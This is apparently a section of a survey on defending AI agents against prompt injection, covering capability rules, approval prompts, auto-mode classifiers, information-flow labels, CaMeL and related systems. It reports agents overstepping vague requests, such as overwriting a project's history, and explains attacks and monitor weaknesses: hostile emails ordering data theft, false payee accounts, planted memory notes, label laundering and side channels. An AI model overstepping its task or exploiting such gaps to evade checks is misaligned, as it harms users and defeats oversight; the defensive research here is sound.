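Some guidelines restrict which powers an agent may have at the same time, rather than setting detailed policies. In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft. If Alice's assistant can read her files and a stranger's email but can't send anything, the stranger can't use it to steal her tax folder.

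Meta published a broader version, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. Under this rule, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things within a session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval. Because the third item includes making changes, the rule also covers payments and deletions, which the trifecta leaves out.

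Both rules are easy to apply but coarse. Paying the plumber involves a stranger's email, a bank account and a transfer, so the Rule of Two would require Alice to supervise it every time.

Memory undermines rules that count these properties session by session. If the assistant works on Alice's tax return on Monday and reads a stranger's web page on Thursday, each session may have only two of the three properties. But if Monday's figures are still in memory, Thursday's session has all three. With the planted note, the untrusted text comes first. The later session has private data and outgoing email, but it looks safe because the assistant hasn't opened a stranger's email that day.

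The same thing can happen within one session if the monitor looks at each turn separately. The assistant might read a hostile email at Alice's third message and open the tax folder at her tenth. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a principle that covers this case: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. If the agent has long-term memory, this restriction has no natural end, because the input may stay in memory after the session is over.

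The monitor could keep a running record of which of the three properties the assistant has, counting everything its memory might contain. But Alice's assistant would probably have all three by the end of its first day, and would then need her approval for every message and payment. To be less restrictive, the monitor would have to track which notes came from strangers and which data each call contains.

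### Asking the user

Progent and the Rule of Two both fall back on human approval, which works only if people read what they approve. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

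A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic had a research firm test 1,053 paid professionals, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through a coding session, the test replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people stop reading the prompts. The participants weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than Alice would, and Anthropic was comparing human approval with one of its own products. Even so, a 5% rejection rate is far too low for a safeguard of last resort.

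Users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. These settings are a form of state, since a rule added to save time on one task still applies when the agent later reads a hostile file.

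The way a program asks for approval seems to affect how people respond. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. That may be because plans give people more to disagree with, but asking Alice a few substantial questions still seems more sensible than asking her many small ones. "Pay £240 to an account you have never used?" is more likely to make her stop and think than a request to approve each mail search.

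Anthropic has responded with auto mode, in which a model handles most approvals. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Reading files and editing them within the project need no approval. Users can write rules that allow other actions, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. A classifier checks riskier actions against more than twenty rules, such as a ban on sending internal data outside. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

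Anthropic has since added further restrictions. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to send them has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of injection attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in this mode, compared with 19.03% when the agent had full access.

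In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Its classifier did less well on 52 real actions in which agents overstepped a vague request, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Longer sessions contain more remarks and approvals that could be misread in this way.

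### What permissions can't see

Permissions work better against the commanded leak than against Alice's other three cases. While the assistant is paying a bill, it has no permission to send email, so it cannot email the tax folder to anyone, however persuasive the stranger's message is.

That protection is weaker if the task requires writing to a stranger. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to answer an enquiry from someone she doesn't know. The policy has to allow an email to that person, and the text could be almost anything. An injection in the enquiry could then make the assistant include her tax figures in the reply. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. It also doesn't cover text shown to the user, which was how EchoLeak got data out of Copilot.

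The false account is hard to stop for the same reason. Alice has asked for a transfer, and the assistant makes one, but to the wrong account. Ma and colleagues call a task "param-open" when the user names the action but leaves details such as the payee to outside content. Of the 57 AgentDojo tasks they used, 36 were param-open. In one of their examples, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker had added a different account to the bill as ordinary payment details. PIGuard let the text through and the agent paid the attacker. With Progent in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 10.1% of param-open cases, compared with 3.1% where the user had specified everything.

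Progent's policy updates could even make the false-account attack worse. Suppose the initial policy allows a transfer of up to £300 to any account. After reading the invoice, the policy model tightens the rule to allow only the account on the invoice. The solver correctly classes this change as a narrowing, so it takes effect without approval, and the assistant can then pay only the thief's account.

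A fixed list of payees works better. If Alice has paid this plumber before, the monitor can block the thief's account without assessing whether the invoice is genuine. If the plumber is new, the genuine account isn't on the list either, so she has to check the account number another way, such as by phone. A limit on the amount at least caps what she can lose.

Permissions can also stop the planted note from doing harm, even though the note stays in memory. When Alice asks the assistant to send an invoice to her accountant, a policy drafted from that request alone would allow only the accountant's address and block the hidden copy. But the policy model may need to look up her accountant in the assistant's memory, so the note could influence the policy too. A compaction summary that attributes the attacker's rule to Alice could have the same effect. And if Alice once approved the extra address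 and chose not to be asked again, the monitor will let the copy through.

Permissions don't help against the prying operator, who can read the assistant's memory without a tool call.

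## Information-flow control: labelling data and checking where it goes

A permission to email a colleague covers both a reply about lunch and a copy of Alice's tax return, because the tool and the recipient are the same. To distinguish them, the reference monitor needs information about where the contents came from. In information-flow control, the harness labels data when it arrives and works out labels for whatever the model produces from it. The monitor checks these labels before a tool runs. Rewording an email doesn't help an attacker, because the check doesn't depend on the wording.

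### Labels and the rule for combining them

The usual labelling scheme goes back to a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as untrusted if an untrusted party may have influenced it, and as trusted otherwise. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. For example, Alice's tax file is trusted and only she may read it, while a stranger's email to her is untrusted and both of them may read it. Alice's own requests normally count as trusted and public.

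When the model or a tool combines data, the result is as untrusted as its least trusted part, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one document and Alice, Carol and Dan may read another, only Alice and Carol may read a summary of both.

Labels are also ordered by how restrictive they are. Untrusted is more restrictive than trusted, and removing someone from a list of permitted readers makes the label more restrictive. Data may flow only to places whose label is at least as restrictive as its own. The combining rule, called the join, gives the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as the label on each part. Labels can therefore only become more restrictive as the agent works, unless someone deliberately makes an exception.

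This rule is imprecise for a language model, because nobody can reliably determine which parts of the context led to a particular tool call. The cautious assumption is that all of them did. The context therefore has a single label, the join of the labels of everything in it, and every tool call the model makes from that context inherits that label.

### The check at the tool

The monitor compares these labels with a policy for each tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The names below are the ones used in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026).

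- Trusted action: the call may go ahead only if the context that produced it is trusted, along with any arguments that matter, such as the payee of a transfer.
- Permitted flow: data may leave only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

A mailbox search changes nothing, so it needs neither rule. A transfer needs the trusted-action rule. For tools that send data out, the developer can require a call to satisfy both rules or at least one. If one is enough, Alice can send her tax return to a new accountant who isn't on the file's list of readers, as long as nothing untrusted is in the context when she asks. This is called robust declassification, which means private data may go to new readers but an attacker can't cause the release. Requiring both rules is safer, but then Alice can't share a file with anyone who isn't already on its list.

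An email can still hijack the assistant under the permitted-flow rule, but the rule limits the damage because the assistant can send data only to people who were already entitled to it.

### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee that information-flow control aims for is noninterference. If two versions of Alice's world differ only in her bank balance, an outsider must see the same thing in both. The integrity form of noninterference requires that replacing one stranger's email with another leave everything marked as trusted unchanged. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the precise definition requires each visible outcome to have the same probability in both worlds.

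A useful agent can't fully satisfy noninterference. Costa and colleagues point out that enforcing it would more or less forbid the agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it has used one that may read secrets. *GIF* (2026) adds that any token in the context may weakly affect any later one, so an analysis that tolerates no flow is either far too cautious or impossible to compute in practice. Many ordinary tasks also require interference. The amount Alice pays has to depend on the plumber's email, and if she says "pay it only if I have enough money", the plumber learns something about her balance.

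Costa and colleagues therefore use a weaker property called explicit secrecy. It requires that, for any given sequence of actions, no secret data flows into anything an outsider can see. It doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) come closer to the ideal in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference that ignores only whether the program finishes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. LLMbda enforces this property by halting any program about to violate it, so a useful program still needs explicit exceptions.

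### Three turns with Alice

Suppose the monitor lets an email go out if it satisfies either rule. In one conversation, Alice asks her assistant about her tax file, then about her new mail, and then for a short message to a colleague.

| Turn | What the assistant reads | Integrity of the context afterwards | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Alice's request | Trusted | Anyone |
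| 1 | Alice's tax file | Trusted | Alice |
| 2 | A stranger's email | Untrusted | Alice |
| 3 | "Tell Ben that Thursday suits me" | Untrusted | Alice |

The stranger's email tells the assistant to send the tax file to an outside address. If the model produces that call, the monitor blocks it. The call fails the trusted-action rule because the context is untrusted, and it fails the permitted-flow rule because the stranger isn't among the readers. The trusted-action rule would also have blocked the call if the email had told the assistant to delete Alice's calendar.

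In turn 3, the model produces a three-word email to Ben, and the monitor refuses this too. The email has nothing to do with the tax file or the stranger's email, but the model wrote it after reading both, so it carries both labels. If Alice had asked for it at the end of turn 1, the context would still have been trusted and the email would have gone out. If she had opened the stranger's email but not the tax file, the assistant could have replied to the stranger, who may read everything in the context, but could not have emailed Ben.

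Nothing later in the conversation will relax the label, so from turn 2 onwards the assistant can't make a payment or email anyone but Alice. This problem, called label creep, is worst for agents that keep state, because a context collects more labels the longer it lasts.

### Ways to keep the assistant useful

One remedy is to hide untrusted text from the model. The harness puts the stranger's email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If Alice wants the email forwarded, the model can use that name in the tool call, and the harness fills in the text. The decision to forward it then comes from a trusted context, even though the message is untrusted. This fails when the model has to know what the email says to choose its next step.

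For such cases, the harness can have a second model with no tools read the hidden email and answer a question in a fixed form, such as yes or no to "Does this ask for a meeting?" A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes or no and three for a choice of eight. An attacker can make the second model give the wrong answer but can't fit an instruction into it. The assistant can then have the second model copy the meeting details into another variable, which the assistant passes to the calendar tool. The attacker still controls those details, so this works better for a calendar entry than for a bank transfer.

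Another remedy is for the harness to handle the message to Ben in a new context that contains only Alice's request. The message then passes the check, but the assistant loses whatever it learned earlier, so this doesn't help if the message depends on that information.

Dividing the work among several agents, each with its own context, has a similar effect. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and no language model. They counted the calls that brought in a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread least when agents could pass data directly to each other, rather than through other agents that then picked up the label. Using more agents also helped, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Even in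 the ideal arrangement, many calls ran under a sensitive label, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a way to relax labels.

The two ways to do this are endorsement, which relabels untrusted data as trusted, and declassification, which releases data to people its label excludes. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a to-do list of ten items, each needing a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten. Otherwise, the user has to approve ten separate calls. But if the user endorses a hostile email by mistake, the monitor will treat everything that email leads to as trusted.

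Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their system. Whether private data may be shared depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to ask about each call that would send it.

Garby and colleagues tested endorsement on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their agent, Randori, writes a program for the task before it sees any outside data, and the program can endorse particular values. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, Randori completed 75% of the tasks with endorsement and 62.5% without, and no attack succeeded either way. The test used only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the difference could be due to chance. With endorsement, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models.

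### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft combined labels, variables and restricted questions in a system called FIDES. It hides a tool result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The model can also open a variable and read the text, but the context then takes on the variable's label.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using an attack in which the injected text names the right tools. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With policy checks, none succeeded against either. The basic agent with checks is therefore as secure as FIDES, but FIDES completes more tasks under the same rules. The table shows how many user tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

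| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES did worse on travel because many of the travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Some of the remaining failures are deliberate, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

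The zero needs qualification. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that any of its attacks uses. A real developer doesn't know in advance where the attacks will be. AgentDojo's scoring also counted a few attacks as successful with the checks on, but the team discounted these after inspecting them. In some, the monitor had blocked the call. Others led to actions that the policy allowed, or changed some text without redirecting the agent. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, but an attacker could still have influenced what the agent wrote. The tests also left out restricted answers, which the team found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

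In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates FIDES with an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker submits a report instructing the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but this labels its context private, and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the monitor blocks the comment. A tool for changing files cannot run while the untrusted report is in the context. Developers can choose to send blocked actions to a person for approval.

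By default, this version hides all untrusted results in variables and sends questions about them to a second model. Its three confidentiality levels (public, private and user identity) are easier to apply than lists of permitted readers, but they can't specify that Alice's accountant may see her tax file and Ben may not.

More worryingly, the framework treats any unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. If the developer of Alice's assistant forgets to label the mail tool, a stranger's email will count as trusted and Alice's private correspondence as public, so both checks will let through what they should block. Microsoft acknowledges this and has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but every forgotten label would then block a task, which may put developers off using the system.

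### RTBAS and the search for the text that mattered

FIDES limits label creep by controlling what enters the context. RTBAS, which Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, published in February 2025, leaves everything in the history and tries to work out which parts the next call needs. For the message to Ben, that would be Alice's request and nothing else. RTBAS has two methods for this:

- A language model acts as a judge. It reads the history, divided into numbered regions, and lists the regions that the next step depends on.
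- A small neural network estimates the same thing from attention scores, which indicate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. The agent first writes a draft of its next step so that there is an output to analyse.

RTBAS joins the labels of the chosen regions and blanks out every region with a more restrictive label before the agent's model produces the call. This limits the harm from the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly leaves out the stranger's email, the email never reaches the model, so its instructions can't influence the call directly. If the judge includes it, the call carries the untrusted label, and the monitor prompts the user. A mistake may ruin the task or interrupt the user needlessly, but it doesn't let an untrusted instruction through with a trusted label. An attacker can still disrupt the task, because the email can affect the judge's choice of what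 to blank out.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it completed almost as many tasks as an undefended agent, losing less than 1% with the judge and 3% with the attention method. The attacks also disrupt the undefended agent, so this comparison understates the loss RTBAS causes. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. On the Slack tasks, many of which involve acting on what a website says, completion fell to 22% with the judge and 33% with the attention method. The tests skipped every call that needed confirmation, so a real user who approved some of them would get more done. Both methods roughly doubled the time and cost per task.

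*Sightline* (2026) reports a more recent attempt to identify the inputs that matter. On an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50% of the unnecessary labels but missed a real flow in 3.9% of episodes. No attack got past the integrity policy in those tests.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that counting only completed tasks is unfair to information-flow control, because a careful company would have someone approve each consequential action by an undefended agent. They therefore measure how many approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes with at most k approvals. The table shows AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini. Prudentia, their own system, is a version of FIDES in which the model can see the labels and policies, plan around them, and ask for endorsement.

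| Agent | Approvals needed across all completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded. WASP's user tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

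These figures assume that people approve harmless calls and reject harmful ones, which Anthropic's experiment with paid professionals gives reason to doubt. People may answer more carefully when they are asked less often, which is the best argument for this approach, but endorsement also makes a careless answer more harmful.

Approvals are a particular problem for coding agents, which run shell commands whose effects are hard to predict from the text. Flowsh (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) runs the command in a sandbox and records which files and websites it reads. It combines their labels and holds back changes to files until it has checked them against the policy. It checks network requests before they leave, because they can't be undone. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee safety, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed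 task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its task completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. None of the 19 attacks succeeded when Flowsh ran without approvals, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

### FlowSeal and requests that look like teamwork

An outsider can also get private data from an agent by asking cleverly, without injecting any commands. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested three such attacks on agents instructed to protect someone's records. The strictest instructions told the agent to get the person's consent whenever it received a request for information. The attacks worked because the agent didn't recognise them as requests for information. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked under one version of the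 instructions and under FlowSeal, the defence the paper proposes.

| Attack | What the outsider does | Leaked with instructions only | Leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | Asks the agent to fill in its part of a joint document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Omission | Lists true and false records and asks the agent to delete the false ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Split channels | Asks for a one-word reply by email and the details on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

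FlowSeal labels records by owner, using information such as an email's sender or a document's access list. Code outside the model intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the code sends the records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked". This second model thus decides whether to declassify the message, and it would probably let Alice's message to Ben through, because "Thursday suits me" reveals nothing about her taxes.

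The guarantee therefore depends on that model's judgement. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that always answered "safe", 24.9% of the items leaked in the shared-work attack. With a rule that always answered "blocked", the agent completed no ordinary tasks. The full system completed 72.4% of them, compared with 75.9% for the best instruction-only defence. When the owner was willing to share, the full system often didn't ask for consent, so only 32.7% of the records reached the intended recipient, compared with 61% or more with the other defences.

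Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study. An attacker who can influence the proposed message might try to include instructions for the checking model, so FlowSeal would need a second defence for an inbox like Alice's.

### When the choice of action reveals the secret

In the omission attack, the agent writes nothing secret, but the records it leaves in place are the true ones. This is an implicit flow, in which someone learns a secret from which actions the agent takes. For example, if Alice's assistant emails a stranger "Thanks, noted" only when her balance is above £10,000, the email's arrival tells the stranger that it is. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover implicit flows.

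The standard remedy is to label decisions as well as data. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's plan step by step and keeps a label for the current branch. If the plan contains "if the balance is above £10,000, send the email", everything inside that branch inherits the balance's label, so the email fails the permitted-flow rule.

Tracking labels only as the program runs can miss leaks caused by steps the program skips. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, a system that turns the user's request into a program. In simplified form, the program sets a public flag to "rich", changes it to "not rich" if the balance is low, and sends an email if the flag is still "rich". When the balance is high, the program skips the line that changes the flag, so the flag never picks up the secret label and the email goes out, revealing that the balance is high. LLMbda prevents this by halting a program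 that tries to change public data inside a branch that depends on secret data.

Halting a program can also leak one bit of information, since an outsider may notice that it stopped. A single bit rarely matters, but if the harness automatically retries failed programs and doesn't track labels between attempts, an attacker may be able to extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

An implicit flow usually reveals much less than a copied file, and blocking all implicit flows would stop much of what Alice wants done. Explicit secrecy therefore seems a reasonable compromise for most of her tasks. It is less reasonable when the secret is a single yes or no, such as whether she has a certain illness.

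### What happens when a label is wrong

The monitor relies entirely on the labels, so a wrong label can defeat it without any attack on the monitor. Zhong and colleagues labelled user-written text as trusted, but in one AgentDojo task that text contained an injection, which RTBAS didn't track. Alice would create the same problem if she pasted a stranger's message into her request.

A tool can also remove a label. Suppose the assistant may send Alice a message containing private data, and another tool returns sent messages with a public label. By sending the data and reading it back, the assistant makes private data public without breaking any rule. To prevent this, every tool that stores data has to return it with at least the restrictions it had when stored.

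Labelling trustworthy data as untrusted is safer than the reverse, but it creates unnecessary work for the user. If the developer marks all email as untrusted, including notes from Alice's accountant, she will face many needless approval requests. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system could raise an email's label to trusted after an injection detector has passed it, but an adaptive attacker who can fool the detector would then get the trusted label too.

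### What labels do for Alice

Labels stop the commanded leak, as the three turns showed, as long as the mail tool marks strangers' emails as untrusted and the tax file lists only Alice as a reader. Unlike permissions, labels can also let the assistant reply to the stranger but block the reply if the assistant's context contains the tax figures.

Whether the monitor stops a payment to the false account depends on the policy for arguments. If the developer requires only that the decision to pay be trusted, the transfer goes through with the thief's number in a variable. If the policy requires a trusted payee, the monitor blocks any transfer to an account number copied from an email, even when the email contains no command, which is an advantage over filters. But it also blocks the plumber's genuine number, so Alice still has to find out which number is right. If she endorses the invoice without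 checking, the thief gets paid.

Like filters and permissions, labels are no use against the prying operator, who could simply change them.

Information-flow control stops the planted note only if the assistant stores the note's label along with its text. The context then becomes untrusted when the assistant retrieves the note weeks later, and the monitor blocks the extra copy of the invoice. Without the label, the assistant retrieves the note as trusted text and the monitor allows the copy to be sent.

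## Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Labels restrict an assistant more the longer it works, because the planner, the model that chooses its actions, reads all incoming text. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding some of that text in variables. A stricter design never lets the planner read untrusted text. The planner works from Alice's request, and a separate model with no tools reads her mail.

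### Fixed plans and two models

In a plan-then-execute agent, the model lists the tool calls for a task before the agent reads any outside text, and the harness runs only those calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to a boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss, whose address is already in the plan. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email, because a model writes it after reading the calendar.

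In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a fuller separation. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the developer assumes that an attacker may take it over at any time. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model produces a call to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text under a variable name. The privileged model then requests a summary of that variable. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary under another name, and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready. When the privileged model produces an instruction to display the summary, the controller replaces the variable name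 with the summary itself. If the email contains an order to forward Alice's tax folder, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't forward anything.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that passes a summary to the privileged model undoes the separation. The quarantined model's answer can also trick Alice, for instance into pasting encoded data into a website. And the privileged model treats everything Alice types as trusted, including hostile text she has copied from elsewhere.

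### CaMeL

The dual-LLM pattern prevents an attacker from changing which actions the assistant takes, but not from corrupting the values those actions use. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

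Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* and built CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a program, so that software can follow each value from where it came in to where it is used. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design. If Alice asks CaMeL to pay the plumber's bill, the program might look like this:

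```
email = search_mail("plumber bill")
bill = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and account number", email)
transfer(amount=bill.amount, account=bill.account)
```

1. The privileged model writes the program from Alice's request and the list of tools, in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Nothing has opened the email yet.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It attaches tags to the email, called capabilities, that record where the email came from and who may read it.
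3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to return an amount and an account number in a set format.
4. The interpreter gives both values the email's tags, because they derive from the email.
5. Before the transfer, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool, a Python function that someone has written in advance. Suppose this policy accepts only account numbers from Alice or her list of payees. The tag shows that this number came from an email, so the interpreter asks Alice.
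6. If she approves, the interpreter makes the transfer.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to leak data. The quarantined model may well follow it, but the model has no tools, and the program has no step that sends anything. The most the model can do is return a wrong amount or account number.

With the false account, the thief only needs to supply a wrong account number. The program is still correct for Alice's request, but it uses the thief's number where the plumber's should go. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so only the policy at step 5 can stop the payment. If the developer's policy checks only the amount, the thief gets paid. A stricter policy stops the transfer but, like a label check, it also holds up a payment to the real plumber until Alice approves it.

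CaMeL may also offer some protection against the prying operator. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on Alice's own device can do it. If the interpreter runs there too, the company that hosts the privileged model sees her requests but not her mail.

### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The drop was much larger in the AutoDojo tests with GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, where CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Writing a whole program before seeing any data is probably harder for a small model than choosing one call at a time.

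CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured several defences on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that CaMeL used the most tokens. On the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent without a defence. The paper's own sanitiser, a kind of filter, used nearly as many output tokens as CaMeL but only half as many input tokens as the undefended agent.

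Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this takes expert knowledge of each setting and that no automatic method exists. If a policy often falls back on asking Alice for approval, she may approve dangerous actions, as people often do with other approval prompts.

CaMeL's developers describe several side channels that can leak secrets even when no forbidden value reaches a tool. If a program fetches an outside page once for every unit of a private number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests. An error that stops the program only for certain private values also reveals something about them. CaMeL's strict mode tags values with the conditions that led to them, which should close leaks like the skipped branch that Garby and colleagues found. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that leaks through timing can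 persist even with strong controls on data.

The policy check happens only when the program reaches a tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that this timing lets the check use facts that aren't known earlier, but that a program can then fail after some of its actions have taken effect. *CaMeLoT* therefore adds checks on the whole program before it runs.

*ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, also checks the plan before running it, and it keeps tool descriptions away from the planner. Planners usually read these descriptions, so the maker of a hostile tool can put instructions in them. ACE's planner receives only the user's request and writes an abstract plan with steps such as "file reader" and "email sender". A separate stage matches these steps to the installed apps, and software then checks where data would flow. ACE stopped every attack from two standard benchmarks and completed more than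 80% of tasks on a test of tool use.

Two models may not be necessary. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, in which a single model works in an ordinary loop but writes its actions as code, and a type checker rejects code that would send data where it isn't allowed to go. TACIT completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL, and only one attack counted as a success. In that attack, the reviews of hotel A contained an attacker's recommendation for hotel B. The agent booked hotel A as asked, but AgentDojo scored the attack as successful because the agent quoted the reviews to the user and so mentioned hotel B by name.

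### False data that contains no command

Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, tested attacks like the false account. They distinguish prompt injection, which is text that tells the agent what to do, from data injection, which is false information that the agent uses while doing what the user asked. For example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a forged guide whose steps install malicious software. The attacker doesn't need to hijack the agent, because the user has already told it to follow the guide.

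To measure this, they added attacks such as phishing links and false information to AgentDojo. The table shows the share of tasks in which each kind of attack succeeded against undefended agents. All four models date from 2024.

| Model | Injected commands | False data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.20% | 45.36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.33% | 52.58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.37% | 38.14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.02% | 34.02% |

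Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the best of the four at resisting injected commands, but it accepted false data three times as often as it obeyed commands. Learning to ignore commands in untrusted text does not necessarily make a model better at rejecting false information in it.

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) splits the agent much as Willison's design does. A trusted agent sees identifiers such as #DATA0 in place of untrusted text, and an untrusted agent reads the text. The untrusted agent has a weaker access token, so an online drive will reject its requests for private files. PFI also alerts the user when untrusted data is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer, and when the trusted agent needs to read untrusted text to choose its next step, as with the installation guide. The user then sees the text and its source, and decides whether to trust it.

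With PFI, neither kind of attack succeeded. Across the four models, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed without falling for an attack rose from 27.84% to 55.67%. Most of the tasks lost with PFI failed because the models mishandled the identifiers. Token use rose by 91%.

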